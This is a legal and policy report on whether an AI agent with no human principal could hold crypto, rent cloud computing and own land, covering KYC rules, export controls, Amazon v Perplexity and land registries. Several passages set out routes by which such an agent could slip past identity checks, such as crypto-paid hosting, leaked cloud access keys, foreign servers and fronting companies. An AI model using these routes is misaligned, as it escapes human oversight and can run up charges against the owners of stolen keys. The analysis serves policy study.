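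On 15 October 2024 that wallet held about $656,000, nearly all of it in GOAT (Arkham, *Terminal Of Truths*, 2024). By 23 January 2025 its holdings had a paper value of $43 million (Vasileva, *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, 2025). They included more than 500 meme coins, which people had donated partly for publicity. One of these, BORI, accounted for more than $25 million. The total greatly overstates what the coins could have sold for, because selling a large amount of a rarely traded coin makes its price collapse.

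Ayrey controlled this money throughout. He wrote in 2024 that he managed the chatbot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar body, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. Blockworks, a crypto news site, noted that Truth Terminal could not yet sign transactions. Ayrey also influenced what the chatbot posted. He said it wrote all its own posts, but in CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* he described choosing between continuations of its text.

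Even close observers could confuse the two owners. The blog brainwormsusa reports that Truth Terminal held about 1.25 million GOAT, but ChainCatcher quotes Ayrey giving the same figure for coins that other people had sent to him personally.

The law does not recognise a gift to software, even if the donors meant to give money to an AI. *Truth Terminal*, an entry in the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki, states that existing law treated the holdings as Ayrey's personal property. The entry is not a strong source, but it fits Vasileva's report that the lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill for coins he could not easily sell.

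The solution was a foundation, which in many countries is a legal person with a purpose and a board but no shareholders. The Truth Terminal Foundation would manage the wallets and intellectual property, and its founders described it as a short-term measure until the chatbot could become an autonomous entity, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. The chatbot still owns nothing, but if Ayrey validly transferred the coins, the foundation owns them and his personal creditors generally cannot take them.

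The foundation's first large sale also depended on people. It privately sold 15 million Fartcoin tokens to a buyer who was supposed to hold them for the long term and not flood the market. An AI agent could have sent the tokens by itself, but only a legal person could have sued if the buyer had broken that promise.

### Exchanges and merchants

Coins are most useful when their holder can exchange them for ordinary money. An exchange that does this generally has to identify its customers, much as a bank does. EU law also requires exchanges to collect information about the sender and recipient of crypto transfers. For larger transfers between a customer's account and a self-custody wallet, the exchange must check whether the customer owns or controls the wallet. An AI agent would need a person to open the account and claim the wallet as their own, and that person could then keep the proceeds.

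Some blockchain programs let anyone swap one coin for another without an account, but they cannot pay dollars into a bank. An agent with no person willing to exchange its crypto for dollars therefore has to find sellers who accept crypto directly.

An ordinary shop has no general duty to identify its customers, though it may not deal with people under government sanctions. Many purchases still point to a person, because a shop that sells a laptop, for example, needs a delivery address and someone there to receive it. Data, software and other digital services can reach the buyer without either.

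In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay on agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person, Pearson argues that an agent that accumulates wealth may not be able to spend it. The agent could earn crypto or even invent its own currency, but the people who sell the hardware and energy it needs mostly want human money. Pearson concludes that wealth outside ordinary institutions is only partly usable, because the agent cannot use it to buy property or enforce a contract. Pearson also concedes that an agent could pay a person to buy hardware or open an account for it.

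Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a way for merchants to find out who is behind a private key. They suggest registering a company with a master key and a known human principal. The master key would authorise other keys with narrower powers, so an investigator could trace any payment back to the company and its principal. A stolen key could be cancelled without affecting the rest. This system would exclude ownerless agents only if merchants refused payments from unregistered keys.

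### Stablecoins and the GENIUS Act

Merchants who accept crypto often prefer stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A company issues the tokens and holds cash or safe investments to back them. Unlike bitcoin, a stablecoin therefore has a company in charge, which can usually freeze tokens at any address. In August 2022, for example, Circle froze about $75,000 of its stablecoin, USDC, at addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned.

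An issuer freezes an address, so it does not need to know who holds the key. A freeze works equally well against a person, a company or an AI agent with a sealed key. Some issuers can also cancel frozen tokens and issue replacements to the rightful owner without needing the key.

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, requires issuers to have this power. They must be technically able to obey a lawful order to seize, freeze or destroy tokens they issued, or block their transfer. The Act also brings issuers under the main US anti-money-laundering law and requires them to identify their account holders. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, and gave regulators until July 2026 to write detailed rules.

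Issuers must identify people who have accounts with them, such as a trading firm that buys $10 million of new tokens directly. Someone who receives $20 of the same tokens from another wallet normally has no account with the issuer and doesn't give it a name. The Act therefore does not by itself stop an AI agent from receiving and spending stablecoins. How closely issuers must check such holders depends largely on the regulators' rules. But an agent that keeps its savings in stablecoins can lose access to all of them at once if a court or agency identifies its address.

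### Payment systems built for agents

Card payments are too expensive for very small purchases. Xu gives a typical minimum fee of 30 cents, while an agent might want to pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from an AI model. In 2025 the American crypto exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol for paying such amounts in stablecoins. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, explain how it works:

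1. The agent requests a web page, a piece of data or some other service.
2. The seller's server replies with the price and payment terms.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer the money, usually in USDC.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

The seller can then provide the service. The protocol requires a signature but no name, so it works the same way whether or not the agent has a principal.

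Many agents do not hold their own keys. Ling and colleagues describe companies that provide agent wallets, keep custody of them for users and top them up from a central fund. The user is then a customer with an account, as at an exchange, and the company can stop the agent from spending.

The same researchers counted 136.7 million x402 payments by people and agents on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. The payments were worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. They counted a further 49.5 million payments, worth $9 million, on Solana, another blockchain, though they had to use a looser method there.

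Most of the payments on Base do not appear to be genuine purchases:

- 21% were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed group of wallets.
- 64% took place within a group of linked wallets. Some of these could be a wallet company's internal transfers.
- 15% went to someone with no identified link to the payer.

The fictitious payments made up 54% of the total value, leaving at most $20.3 million that could be genuine. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to services they could name, about $670 a day. They explain that the number of payments is easy to inflate because facilitators cover the fees. Anyone could reproduce the entire count, and the facilitators would pay the fees of about $356,000.

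Agents also had little to buy. A Coinbase directory listed 25,163 services that accepted payment on Base, but these had only 811 different payment recipients, and only 249 of those recipients had ever earned $10 or more.

These figures cover one protocol, so they do not include everything that AI agents buy with crypto. They also cannot show how many agents act without a principal, because nothing on the blockchain identifies who controls a wallet. One operator may run thousands of the 491,587 wallets that made payments on Base.

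Paying first is risky for a buyer who cannot sue. Xu suggests a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it automatically. One agent deposits the payment, another performs a calculation, and the program pays once it has verified a mathematical proof that the result is correct. This protects both sides without a court, but only if a program can check the work. A program could not easily check whether a logo was attractive or a legal opinion was sound.

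An agent that earns and spends this way still has to run on somebody's computer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which investigates whether AI systems could pay for their own survival, notes that today's agents typically depend on computing power that a human operator provides.

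## Cloud and computing accounts

Most AI agents run on rented computers. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, owns data centres and rents out their computing power over the internet. The customer opens an account, starts a server within minutes and typically pays by the hour or the second. The customer gets a contract and passwords, but the provider keeps title to the machines.

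If every provider had to identify its customers as a bank does, an agent with no principal would struggle to keep running, even if it had enough cryptocurrency to pay its bills. China and India impose such a duty. No known US or EU law imposes one on cloud providers generally, although the US government now expects some data centres to find out who is using large numbers of advanced AI chips.

### Countries that require identification

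China's Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, bars internet companies from providing cloud services, server hosting or domain names to customers who do not give their real identity. People normally prove their identity with an identity card and companies with a business licence, and an AI agent has neither.

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued similar directions in April 2022. Cloud providers, data centres and firms that rent out virtual servers must record each customer's validated name, address and telephone number, the purpose of the rental and, if the customer is a company, its owners. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions also cover virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and browsing. Several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from India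 rather than keep the records. ExpressVPN kept offering Indian internet addresses from machines in Singapore and Britain. An AI agent could also avoid the Indian rule by renting a server in another country.

The EU's closest equivalent is a rule in its NIS2 cybersecurity directive that requires companies that register domain names to collect and verify the holder's name, email address and telephone number. An EU regulation on electronic evidence, which has applied since August 2026, lets prosecutors order a cloud provider to hand over the customer details it holds, but does not require the provider to collect any.

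### The US proposal of January 2024

The US Commerce Department came close to a general rule in January 2024, when it proposed requiring providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which is rented computing that customers can run their own software on, to check the identity of foreign customers. The government's main concern was hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the official text of the proposal, traces the plan to an executive order of January 2021. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) explains that the proposal also carried out President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

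A provider would have had to do the following:

1. Find out whether each new customer, or any of the customer's beneficial owners, was foreign.
2. Collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, method of payment and internet addresses.
3. Verify the customer's identity, and have a procedure for refusing or closing the account if it could not.
4. Certify its identification programme to the Commerce Department every year.

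The first step would have affected American customers as well, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone. It would also have stopped an AI agent from applying on its own behalf, because the proposal divided customers into US and foreign persons, and both groups included only individuals and organisations.

The duty extended to foreign companies that resell computing power from American providers. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the Secretary of Commerce could also have exempted some providers and restricted customers from particular countries.

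The proposal also covered AI training. If a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report it to the department within 15 days, identifying the customer and estimating how much computation the training would use. The department left the exact size of a "large" model to be decided later.

Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, compared the plan to the financial industry's customer checks and called it potentially burdensome. They pointed out that its definition of IaaS was broad enough to include proxy services, which relay a user's internet traffic, and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers so that they load faster. A firm that provided only content delivery would therefore have needed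 a customer identification programme.

The comment period closed in April 2024, and the Commerce Department is not known to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the training report. The customer checks had a separate basis in a 2021 order from Trump's first term, so the government could revive them under that order without a new statute.

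### Export rules on remote access to chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for most of that time Chinese companies could still rent the chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The bureau concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014.

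The bureau began to narrow the gap in May 2025, when it issued guidance warning that an American cloud provider might need a licence if it knew a customer was training an AI model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under the main export-control statute.

In the same month the bureau made customer checks a condition for some chip sales. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows the government to consider, case by case, exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must describe the recipient's know-your-customer procedures and list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. So a Chinese cloud company that wants these chips has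 to screen its customers to satisfy an American regulator as well as a Chinese one.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill of June 2026, takes a much lighter approach. Cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would not require providers to ask who their customers are.

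The most important change took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop buyers from avoiding the chip controls by using data centres in third countries.

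The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Renting that many at $3 an hour each would cost about $2,300 an hour, or $20 million a year. The rule adds together the chips in data centres that are linked to work as one, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between two connected buildings.

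The rule requires data centres "to perform robust due diligence on their customers", as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). This includes looking for direct and indirect owners in the embargoed countries. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Nvidia has warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

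An AI agent with no principal has no headquarters or parent company, so the rule does not mention it. But a data centre that rents hundreds of chips to an unidentified customer cannot rule out a Chinese owner. Under US export law, a firm can "know" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and deliberately not asking is no defence. The data centre would probably ask for ownership papers before signing and turn away an agent that had none.

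If the bureau counts all of a data centre's Chinese customers together towards the 12 million threshold, a provider with thousands of small customers may need to know where each of them is based. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the counting method among the main points companies should comment on. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

### What providers ask for by contract

Outside these rules, cloud providers mostly decide for themselves what information to require. Amazon Web Services requires a valid email address and a valid form of payment. New customers also confirm a telephone number by entering a code. Microsoft Azure asks for a telephone number and a bank card, and does not accept prepaid cards. Google has told people signing up for a free trial of its cloud that it asks for card details to make sure they are not robots, but software with access to a card would also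 pass this check.

Cloud providers' terms assume that the customer is a legal person. Anyone who accepts Amazon's customer agreement declares that they can lawfully enter into contracts, which an AI agent signing up for itself could not truthfully do. The agreement also makes customers responsible for nearly everything that happens under their account, whether or not they authorised it. Google's cloud terms make the customer responsible for any use of the account. If a company's agent starts 500 servers instead of five, the company will probably have to pay for all 500 unless the provider waives the bill.

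Cloud providers collect more identity information when a government requires it. In India, Amazon Web Services asks new customers for official identity details, which it does not routinely request from American customers.

An agent may also need an account with an AI company. Many agents run a fairly simple program on a rented server and send difficult questions to a large AI model at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which charges for each answer. In April 2025 OpenAI began to require identity verification from organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models in their own software. A human must present a government identity document, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China.

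An agent can avoid this second account by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The agent then needs a more powerful server, but only the cloud provider can ask who the customer is.

### Why a card or telephone number is weak evidence

A payment card usually leads to a person, but the cloud provider does not identify them. The provider sees a card number, a name and a billing address, and learns from the card network that the payment went through. The bank that issued the card checked the customer's identity years ago and keeps that information. An investigator has to get the card details from the provider and then the account holder's name from the bank, and this process can fail at several points.

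| What the customer supplies | What the provider learns | How the trail may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bank card | A bank accepted the payment | The card is stolen, or its holder lets an agent use it unsupervised |
| Telephone number | Somebody can receive a code on it | The number is rented, or comes from a prepaid SIM card bought for cash |
| Company name and tax number | The company appears in official records | The named director has left the software in charge |
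| Cryptocurrency | A wallet sent the money | Nobody knows who holds the key |

The last row matters most to an agent without a principal. The largest clouds generally do not accept cryptocurrency from new customers, but some small hosting companies do, and they ask for little more than an email address. Akash, an online marketplace for computing power, works without ordinary accounts. A customer publishes a request, computer owners bid for it, and the customer pays from a crypto wallet. The owners are still people and companies, but they do not need to know who the customer is.

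An agent can also use somebody else's account. Cloud customers give their programs access keys, which are long passwords for software. These keys often leak when a programmer publishes code that contains them. Criminals search for leaked keys and run their own work at the victim's expense. An agent could do the same until the victim noticed the charges.

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the best AI models of the time struggled to pass cloud providers' identity checks, and models have become far more capable since.

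Providers examine large orders more closely, for commercial as well as legal reasons. Someone who rents a $10-a-month server and disappears costs the provider $10, while an unpaid bill for 1,000 AI chips can reach tens of thousands of dollars in a day. Advanced chips are also scarce, so large cloud providers often give new accounts no access to them at first. The customer has to apply for a higher limit and may have to explain the purpose. A customer who wants thousands of chips for a year normally negotiates a contract with the provider's sales staff, who will want to know that the customer can pay. An agent trying to rent enough computing power to train a large model would therefore have to deal with people who have reasons to question it, while an agent renting only enough to keep itself running probably would not.

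### Amazon v Perplexity

An account's owner may be willing to let an agent use it even if the company that runs the service objects. The leading American case on this conflict is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, a US company that makes an AI search engine and a web browser called Comet. Baker McKenzie described the case in June 2026, while the appeal was pending. It concerns Amazon's shop rather than its cloud, but many online services have similar terms.

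Comet includes an AI assistant that can find products on Amazon and buy them through the customer's own password-protected account. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of how it works:

1. The user tells the assistant what to look for.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
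3. The servers send back instructions for moving around Amazon's website.
4. The assistant carries them out.

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the shop. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a distinctive user-agent string, a short text that identifies a browser's software to a website. Amazon could have used this text to recognise and block the assistant.

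Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Both prohibit accessing a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's users had authorised its AI assistant, but Amazon had not.

A 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, helped Amazon. The company Power Ventures had collected Facebook users' data with their consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had objected. It compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person in, even though the friend gave permission.

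On 9 March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win whether or not the customers had given permission.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The judges decided that Perplexity probably did not "access" Amazon's computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute, one of the groups that had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, summarises the reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*: the user accesses Amazon, with the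 help of Perplexity's tool. The users had accounts and Amazon's permission to shop, so their access was authorised. Similarly, US contract law treats an AI agent's purchase as the purchase of whoever uses the agent.

The panel also thought that an order against Perplexity would unnecessarily burden the company and hold back a new technology. But Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and set no general principle for AI agents. On 10 September the court rejected a further challenge from Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

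Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. No later ruling is known. If Amazon can prove that those servers play a larger part than the judges believed, it could argue that the judges' reasoning does not fit the facts.

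A day earlier Amazon had begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent breached Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also has its own interest in blocking agents, since shoppers who use them do not see its personalised product pages.

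The customer's permission is therefore enough, for now and on these facts, to keep Perplexity from being treated as a hacker. But Amazon does not have to serve the assistant and can block software it recognises, and a customer who uses the assistant may be breaking a contract.

The judges' August reasoning would be harder to apply to an agent that runs by itself in a data centre and logs in while its owner is asleep. They stressed that Comet's assistant depended on directions from its user, and an agent with no principal has no user to direct it.

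Cloud providers have less reason than shops to turn software away. They design their services for programs to use, and issue access keys so that programs can log in, start servers and shut them down. A provider is more likely to object to unpaid bills or attacks on other computers than to the absence of a human operator.

### Proposals for identifying customers and agents

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer checks that would apply only to the largest users of computing power. Providers would identify customers whose use exceeded a threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government, which would adjust the threshold as technology changed. They argued that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but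 an exported chip is hard to get back.

A high threshold answers much of the objection about cost. A $2 identity check would take a large part of the revenue from a one-month rental of a $5 server, but almost none of the revenue from a $20 million contract. Small providers would suffer most from a general duty to check identity, since they would need new staff and systems for customers who bring in little money. Customers who disliked the checks could also move to a provider abroad, as Indian VPN users could.

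The threshold also protects the privacy of customers who need fewer than 760 advanced AI chips, such as a journalist who hosts a website for anonymous tips or a dissident who runs a private server. They have good reasons not to send a passport scan to a hosting company, which could misuse it, lose it to hackers or have to hand it to a hostile government.

A scheme that exempts small customers would miss most ownerless agents. An agent that uses a commercial model needs only a cheap server, and even one that runs its own open-weight model may need only a few chips. The proposals aim mainly at people who might train dangerous models, and a threshold low enough to catch a single agent would also catch a great many ordinary customers.

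Other proposals would identify the agent as well as the customer. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation or task. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it, including who is responsible for it and whether it has caused trouble before. A cloud provider that received complaints about an agent could then stop that instance without closing the customer's whole account.

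Websites can already use a version of this idea called Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare has promoted. An agent signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the agent's operator has published. The signature is very difficult to forge without the private key, unlike a user-agent string, which any program can copy. The method would let Amazon distinguish Perplexity's assistant from Meta's, and both from a human shopper.

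Companies have reasons both to adopt it and to avoid it. An agent that identifies itself may get access to sites that block unknown software, but it also becomes easier to block, which is why Perplexity refused Amazon's request. An ownerless agent could also publish its own key and build a record of good behaviour under it, but nobody could be sued if the agent later misbehaved. Providers would have to require a verified person behind every key to keep such agents out.

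Even then, the checks would apply only to rented computers. Someone who owns a computer with a good graphics chip can run an open-weight agent at home without a provider checking their identity.

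## Land registries and patents: who may be entered as owner

An AI agent that wanted to stop renting servers would need its own computers and a building to keep them in. Buying a building anonymously is harder than buying computing time anonymously, because a public office keeps either a register of who owns each plot of land or copies of the deeds that transfer it. Public offices also grant patents, which let an inventor stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years. The best-tested cases on AI and ownership involve patents, because the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler has spent years asking patent offices to accept a machine as an inventor.

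### England and Wales, where registration confers title

Under the Land Registration Act 2002, a buyer of registered land in England and Wales becomes its legal owner only when HM Land Registry enters their name in the register. If a forger tricks the registry into entering the wrong name, the registry or a court can correct the entry, and innocent people who lose money can claim compensation from the registry.

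A typical purchase has five steps:

1. The buyer and seller sign a written contract.
2. The seller signs a transfer deed in front of a witness.
3. The buyer pays, and files a property tax return that asks for an identification number, such as a National Insurance number or a company's tax reference.
4. The buyer's conveyancer, a solicitor or other licensed property lawyer, applies to the registry.
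5. The registry enters the buyer as owner, and legal title passes.

HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 67* explains what evidence of identity the registry requires. In most frauds somebody impersonates the seller, but the registry requires evidence of the buyer's identity as well. If both sides have conveyancers, the application names them, and the registry relies on their checks on their own clients. If one side has no conveyancer, the conveyancer who applies must either confirm that someone has taken sufficient steps to verify the unrepresented party's identity or send in an identity form for that party.

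A doctor, dentist, accountant, financial adviser or member of Parliament can vouch for someone's identity by completing one version of HM Land Registry's form ID3. According to *Completing form ID3*, both people must hold a current British passport and have known each other for at least a year. They must not be relatives or take part in the same transaction. An AI agent might meet the one-year requirement, but it would not have a passport.

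The registry also encourages conveyancers to check identity digitally. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 81* describes a standard that combines biometric and cryptographic checks, which in practice means comparing a person's face with the photograph on their passport's chip. An AI-generated video might pass the face comparison, but the chip carries a government's digital signature, which is extremely hard to forge.

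HM Land Registry's *Evidence of identity (PG67)* (2008) says that a person without a conveyancer does not have to provide an identity form if the plot is worth £6,000 or less. However, a qualified valuer must certify the price, and the registry can still ask for proof of identity. These details come from the September 2025 version of the guide, which the registry updated again on 2 November 2026.

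An AI agent with a human-sounding name might use this exception to get a small field registered in that name. It would probably still not own the field, because the 2002 Act confers title on "a person" whom the registry enters as owner, and software is not a person.

### Children and foreign companies as landowners

English law has long provided for owners who cannot manage land themselves. The Law of Property Act 1925 prevents anyone under 18 from holding a legal estate, the kind of ownership that the registry records. A child who inherits a house is entitled to its whole value, but adults must hold the legal title in trust for the child. If a seller transfers a house to a child alone, the seller keeps the title as the child's trustee.

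The arrangement works because a child is a legal person. The child can own the benefit of the house, an adult can sue the trustees on the child's behalf, and the child can usually demand the title at 18. An AI agent could not take the child's place. If a seller signed a transfer to an AI agent, the seller would have no one to hold the house in trust for, except perhaps whoever had supplied the money.

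Foreign companies can own land in England and Wales, but HM Land Registry must be satisfied that the company is legally distinct from its members and has the power to own land there, according to the registry's *New practice guide 78*. Since 2022, a foreign company has also needed an identification number from a separate register of overseas entities. *Practice guide 78* says the registry will not enter a foreign company without this number as the owner of a freehold or of a lease granted for more than seven years.

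To get the number, the company must take reasonable steps to identify its beneficial owners and send their details to Companies House, the UK's company register (Simmons & Simmons, *A practical guide to the Register of Overseas Entities*, 2023). If it finds none, it must give details of the people who manage it. The company must also update the information every year, so a human manager who left would eventually have to come off the register.

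The 2022 statute defines a legal entity as a company, partnership or other body that is a legal person under the law that governs it. If a foreign country made an AI system a legal person, the system might count as an overseas entity. It would still have to name a human manager, unless it could name another legal person instead.

### The United States, where offices record deeds

Most American land offices record deeds but do not guarantee who owns the land. An owner transfers land by signing a deed and delivering it to the new owner, called the grantee. The grantee then usually takes the deed to a county office, which copies and indexes it. Recording protects the grantee if the seller later tries to sell the same land to someone else, but it does not validate an invalid deed. A few states, including Minnesota, also run registers that guarantee title to some of their land.

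A clerk who records a deed checks its form, for example whether a notary has confirmed the seller's signature. The grantee normally does not sign, and the clerk does not check that the grantee exists. Someone could therefore record a deed today that names an AI agent as grantee.

Suppose Rosa signs a deed giving her cabin to "Manfred, an AI agent", and the county records it. Under the ordinary American rule, a deed needs a grantee capable of owning land, and a deed to a non-existent person is void. The cabin would still belong to Rosa, so she would owe the property tax, and her creditors could take the cabin.

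A false name alone does not make a deed void, because the rule concerns who the grantee is. A woman who buys a house under an invented name generally gets title, because she exists and the deed was meant for her. Courts have also upheld some deeds to companies that had not finished registering, either by treating the deed as taking effect once the company existed or by refusing to let the seller deny that the company existed. An AI agent could use that exception only by getting a person to form a company.

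Suppose next that Manfred sells the cabin for $80,000 to Bill, who doesn't know that Manfred is software. A void deed transfers no title, so Manfred has nothing to sell and Bill would probably not own the cabin. A court might still protect Bill if Rosa's recorded deed had misled him. Someone who innocently accepts stolen cryptocurrency from a human thief is much safer, because Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code generally lets them keep it.

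### What title insurers and lenders check

Because county records do not guarantee title, American buyers and lenders usually buy title insurance, which pays out if someone else has a claim to the land. The insurer or its agent searches the records before issuing a policy. A search of the records for Rosa's cabin would show the deed to Manfred, and Bill's insurer would probably refuse to cover the sale until Rosa had signed a new deed or a court had settled who owned the cabin.

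Title companies pay less attention to buyers than to sellers. The American Land Title Association (2026), the industry's trade body, told a federal appeals court in August that they mainly check whether the seller owns the property and has the capacity to transfer it. It said that the only identity check takes place when a notary authenticates a signature, and that insurers do not need to know who owns a company that buys a house. The association was arguing against a rule that would have made its members collect this information, so it had reason to stress how unusual the task would be, though it had little to gain from understating the checks they already make.

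Buyers who borrow face closer scrutiny, because a mortgage lender wants to know who will repay the loan and a bank must carry out its usual identity checks. An AI agent would therefore do best to buy through a company, without a loan. American regulators have tried to close this gap because money launderers use the same method.

### FinCEN's rule on unfinanced home sales

In August 2024, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau whose rules also govern banks' identity checks, issued a rule on homes that companies and trusts acquire without a loan from a lender that has anti-money-laundering duties. The rule required title companies and others who handle such transfers to report the buyer's human beneficial owners. FinCEN's *Residential Real Estate Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it covered houses, flats and buildings for up to four families, as well as land on which the buyer intended to build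 such housing. Sales to human beings in their own names were exempt.

The rule took effect on 1 March 2026, and a federal court in Texas set it aside nationwide on 19 March (Gibson Dunn, *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide*, 2026). Congress had authorised FinCEN to require reports of suspicious transactions, but the judge held that FinCEN could not treat every unfinanced sale to a company or trust as suspicious. FinCEN had also relied on a power to require "appropriate procedures", but the judge said FinCEN's reading of that power "smuggles expansive reporting authority" into the provision (Greenberg Traurig, *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*).

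A federal judge in Florida had upheld the rule a month earlier, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Fidelity National Financial, Inc. v. Bessent* (2026) lists the appeal of that ruling as pending. The government appealed the Texas decision on 11 May and argued in an August brief that the judge had misapplied his own reading of the statute, according to MLex's *US judge 'misapplied' statutory interpretation in real estate rule, FinCEN says* (2026). No appeals court is known to have decided either case by early December 2026, and title companies do not have to file reports in the meantime.

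Steve Gottheim, general counsel of the American Land Title Association, estimated in the association's *The FinCEN Rule in Limbo* that the Texas appeal would take eight to 12 months. He thought a final decision could come as late as spring 2028 if the Supreme Court took the case. He also noted that FinCEN could issue geographic targeting orders, which temporarily require reports on certain sales in particular places. FinCEN has said that if the rule returns, it will not require reports on sales that closed while the court's order was in force.

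For a company directed by an AI agent, the rule would have added another point at which somebody had to name a human. A title company could not file an incomplete report, and it risked penalties if the buyer refused to cooperate. The association surveyed more than 1,300 professionals about the rule's brief time in effect and found that many buyers had refused to provide information.

Without the rule, the title company can complete a cash sale without learning who owns the buyer. The money still usually arrives by bank transfer, so a bank has already identified somebody. The association similarly argues that the rule duplicated what banks already do. That argument is weaker if the buyer pays in cryptocurrency from a self-custody wallet.

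### Thaler, DABUS and the right to a patent

In 2018 Thaler applied for two British patents, one for a food container and the other for a flashing light that attracts attention in an emergency. He said that DABUS, an AI system he owned, had invented both by itself, and he claimed the patents as the system's owner. The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023).

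The patent office and the courts accepted Thaler's account of the facts without testing whether DABUS had invented anything. The judges had to decide only what the Patents Act 1977 meant. They did not consider whether the law should allow patents for machine-made inventions, which they regarded as a question of policy.

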